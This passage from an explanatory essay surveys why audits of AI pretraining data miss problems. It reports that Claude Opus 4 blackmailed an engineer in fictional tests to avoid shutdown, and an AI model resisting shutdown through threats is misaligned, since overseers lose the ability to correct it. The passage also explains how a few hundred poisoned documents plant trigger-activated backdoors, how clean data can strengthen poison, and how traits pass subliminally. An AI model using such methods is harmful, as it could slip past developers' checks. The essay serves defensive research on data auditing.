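| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text, so the category is not rare. But how a model chooses between two written answers may not reliably predict what it would do with real tools and real consequences.

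Anthropic has a similar explanation for blackmail by AI models. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the company first suspected the rewards used in later training but now believes the behaviour came from web text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Tice and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence because they trained models with and without such text.

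### Exploring without a list

Auditors can use exploratory methods to look for patterns without a list of categories. In clustering, software represents each document as a vector, with similar documents given similar vectors, and groups nearby vectors together. The auditor reads a few documents from each group and names it. A topic map plots the same vectors in two dimensions, where large groups appear as separate patches of points. Dodge and colleagues used clustering to discover that much of what C4's blocklist removed was about science, medicine or law. Clustering could also show an auditor a group of robot stories that they hadn't thought to look for.

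These methods are much worse at finding small groups. If software sorts 410 million documents into 10,000 clusters, the average cluster has 41,000 documents. Even if 250 bad documents all fall in one such cluster, they make up only 0.6% of it, and an auditor who reads 20 documents from that cluster has a 12% chance of seeing one. The vectors also mostly capture subject and style, so an accurate article about a drug and one with the wrong dose would probably have similar vectors. A topic map loses more information by reducing hundreds of dimensions to two, so unrelated documents can appear side by side.

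An AI agent can follow up on what it notices, as in the audit of Slovak web text by Šuppa and colleagues. The audit's three runs agreed fairly well on the largest problems, since every run found the page farm and adult spam. Six of the seven rules came from only one run, but the rules cover just four kinds of defect, including these two, so that count may overstate how many new defects further runs would find.

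The three audit runs used the same model and tools, so they could all have missed the same defects even though their results agreed. Each run could read at most 300 random documents, which gave it a 3% chance of seeing a defect that affects one document in 10,000. Counts over the whole corpus help only with defects that show up in the metadata, such as an unusual number of pages on one host.

### Text the detector can't read

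A detector's published recall applies only to the kinds of text its makers tested. Suppose a detector finds 80% of harmful documents in English and 20% of those in other languages, and that 40% of the harmful documents are not in English. Its overall recall is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%, or 56%. FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages, and for most of them nobody has the labelled examples needed to measure recall.

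Some people disguise what they write with misspellings and slang, and they can also encode a whole passage so that it looks like random characters. Large models can decode some common encodings, but most detectors for harmful text would not recognize the passage's content. A quality filter might remove the passage because it looks like junk, but the auditor would not learn what it contained.

Audits can also miss words inside images. In the CommonPool audit, the software flagged names in the writing in images far more often than in captions, so an audit of the captions alone would have missed most of them. Scanned books and PDFs cause a milder version of the problem, because text recognition makes mistakes and an exact search misses a word if even one letter is misread.

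### Text added after the audit

Developers often change the training data after the stage an auditor can examine. Many finish with midtraining on a smaller set of selected text. Tice and colleagues found that adding stories about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of training produced most of their benefit. Late additions can therefore matter more than their size suggests, and an audit of the main web corpus would not include them.

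Developers also repeat documents. To keep the filtered corpus at its original size, Tice and colleagues replaced the removed documents with extra copies of others, so the 500 billion tokens of the main stage included only 453.5 billion unique tokens. The Olmo 3 developers repeated their best pages up to seven times. If 50 unwanted documents were among those pages, an audit of the corpus before repetition would count 50, but the model could train on as many as 350 copies, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a text.

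An audit of web text would miss training data from other sources, including synthetic data that may not exist yet when the auditor examines the crawl. For example, Tice and colleagues used six models to write 14.9 million documents (about 11 billion tokens). They later trained their own models on 2.15 million example conversations, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

### How few documents can matter

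Even a complete audit of the right text can miss a few hundred documents. These hardly affect a property like average toxicity, but they can matter a great deal if someone planted them deliberately, which is known as data poisoning. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, as researchers had generally assumed. If so, larger corpora would be safer.

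The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models got more than 20 times as much as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

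The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A random sample of a million documents from a corpus the size of O'Brien and colleagues' would probably miss all 250.

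The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. This may be because the trigger almost never appears in clean data, so adding more does little to weaken what the model has learned about the trigger.

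The 250 documents made models write gibberish, a simple behaviour chosen because researchers can measure it without further training. More complicated behaviours may need more examples. The language-switching backdoor weakened when training continued on clean text, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. Their largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's larger model trained on 5.5 trillion, about 21 times as many.

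Souly and colleagues also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A quality filter might well have removed pages that end in gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found that filters mostly check a document's form, so a filter would be less likely to remove fluent text with false content.

### Poison that works better when diluted

A constant number of poisoned documents is worrying because adding clean data doesn't seem to dilute their effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect in which clean data makes the poison work.

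Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on requests answered with American bird names from an 1838 book. In the poisoned examples, the requests began with the name Michael and the answers were bird names that are no longer used. The clean examples were the same requests from James or Alice, answered with names that are still in use. The researchers then asked the model general questions.

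After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, the model answered Michael like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%, while answers to other names rarely changed. The language model that judged the answers was found to be lenient, but leniency alone would not explain so large a difference between the names.

They found the same pattern in other settings:

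| Behaviour tested with the trigger present | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading marked images of other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment result is the most relevant to safety but also the smallest. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time even before training. All the training sets in that experiment had 970 examples, and replacing four fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers.

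The proposed explanation is that the bird question and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can associate the odd answers with either one. It tends to associate them with the question, which is more prominent, so later conversations about other topics are unaffected. In the clean examples, the same question usually gets a modern answer, which leaves the name as the explanation for the old ones.

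Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that appears with the trigger is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + *c* ÷ *p* + *c* ÷ (*a* + *q* × *n*)),

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean examples to 1 for examples of exactly the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists blaming the question and the trigger, and the researchers chose 50 and 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the share is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76%. Adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

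The equation reproduces the general shape of the results but can't explain all of them, such as why one model learned a behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The experiments involved fine-tuning small models on artificial datasets, not pretraining. A web corpus contains ordinary text on almost every subject, so it might provide the necessary contrast by accident, but nobody has tested this.

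An auditor might train a small model on a suspicious batch of data alone, see no change and approve the batch. That test is sensible, but the same batch could still produce a backdoor when it is part of the full mixture.

However, clean data often weakens the effect of poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of human preference ratings, which developers use to train chat models. In that study, poisoning less than about 5% of the ratings failed to create a backdoor that worked regardless of the request.

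### Facts and traits that no document states

The bird names also suggest that harm can come from documents that look harmless. None of the answers mentions the 19th century, and "Swallow-tailed Hawk" is an innocent answer to a request for a bird. The model began answering as if it were in the 19th century because the examples had that period in common.

A model could infer private facts by combining documents that each pass an audit. Suppose one page says that a town's only baker has epilepsy, and another, written years later, names the person who owned its bakery. A privacy filter that examines each page separately would probably keep both, but a model trained on them might connect the name with the illness. Researchers don't know how often models make such connections from web-scale training data, and a document-by-document audit can't measure it.

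In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that appears unrelated to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model on the lists, it named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

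Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

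When a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased negative sentences about them, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies, a model trained on the paraphrases still shifted toward preferring dolphins, by 18.1 points. An auditor reading those paraphrases would expect them to reduce that preference, if they had any effect.

Clarke and colleagues combined subliminal learning with dilution. They had a model instructed to answer only in German write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. A model trained on the same lists mixed with 100,000 written without the instruction answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

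In the original experiments, subliminal learning worked mainly when the model that generated the training data and the model trained on it started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that neither condition is strictly necessary. They observed the effect when training all of a model's parameters and, much more weakly, between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. Within the same model, 97% of the trained copies favoured the target animal more than any comparison copy did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those copies. Between two model families, Pythia and OLMo, this happened in only 14% of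 cases, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

The experiments also differ from a normal training pipeline. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), most researchers give the first model its trait through instructions or by altering its activations, not by training it. Nearly all the traits are harmless preferences, although Gisler and colleagues note that the original researchers also passed on misaligned behaviour through numbers.

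If reading the text doesn't help, an auditor could try to identify the responsible examples by their estimated influence on the model. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this with three models and three animals for each. EK-FAC, the influence method that approximates the Hessian, worked very well in one case, where the 30% of examples it ranked highest were enough to pass on a preference for dogs in full. It was much less reliable for elephants in the same model. In a larger model, its scores for whole examples were close to useless for every animal except dogs. An auditor would also need to know which trait to look for, since the method estimates influence on a chosen behaviour.

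Someone who knows how a screen works might deliberately create data that passes it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

### Finding content does not prove that a model learned it

Conversely, finding something in a corpus does not show that the model knows it or will act on it. In the same experiments, the models trained on 100 poisoned documents did not acquire the backdoor, and the 5,000 German-influenced lists had no measurable effect on their own.

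Even a large amount of bad text can have less effect than expected. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI to a model's training data. Misaligned answers rose from 45% to 51% on questions the documents covered, but did not change on the others. After both models were given the same further training as assistants, this model gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that training on more examples of a behaviour may make it easier to remove later, as Li and colleagues had proposed for toxic text from 4chan.

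A model can also learn something it doesn't normally use. It may be able to recognise an insult but rarely write one, or have a backdoor that stays inactive until someone enters the trigger. Only testing the model can show what it has learned, but ordinary tests will miss a behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger.

For working passwords and abuse images, none of this matters, because their presence in a corpus is already a problem.

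### What an audit can still contribute

Auditors can reply that few of them claim to prove a model safe. If the detector works, a sample can set an upper limit on the share of a corpus that some kind of content makes up. That limit is useful when the amount of such content matters. For example, a developer can learn that pornography makes up at most 0.1% of a corpus, even though the same sample could easily miss 250 poisoned documents.

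Incomplete removal can also reduce risk. Filtering out most text about AI cut misaligned answers from 45% to 31%, even though the blocklist must have missed some of it. The *Deep Ignorance* filter made biology knowledge much harder to restore. But removal isn't always the best response to what an audit finds. Adding good examples of AI behaviour worked better than removing bad ones, and the benefit lasted through further training. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Average scores on general ability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

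When a trait leaves no visible sign in the text, records of the text's origin are more useful than another content filter. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote each synthetic document and testing that model for unwanted traits. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source before mixing data, because these could act as triggers, but they have not tested this. Developers can also change the training itself. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called liminal training greatly reduced the transfer of traits while preserving most of what the model was supposed to learn, and that it worked better than paraphrasing the data.

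Combining audits with tests of the finished model helps most when the two have different weaknesses. Suppose an audit misses 20% of serious problems and the tests miss 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of problems escape both. If the tests also miss everything the audit misses, 20% escape both, which is no better than the audit alone. A backdoor created by a few hundred ordinary-looking documents could easily escape both if nobody has guessed its trigger.

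Souly and colleagues point out that the defender does have one advantage. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then examine the data and the model as often as necessary. This advantage depends on the developer having kept the exact training data. If someone discovers a trigger phrase two years later, the developer can search an index of that data and find every document containing the phrase within seconds.
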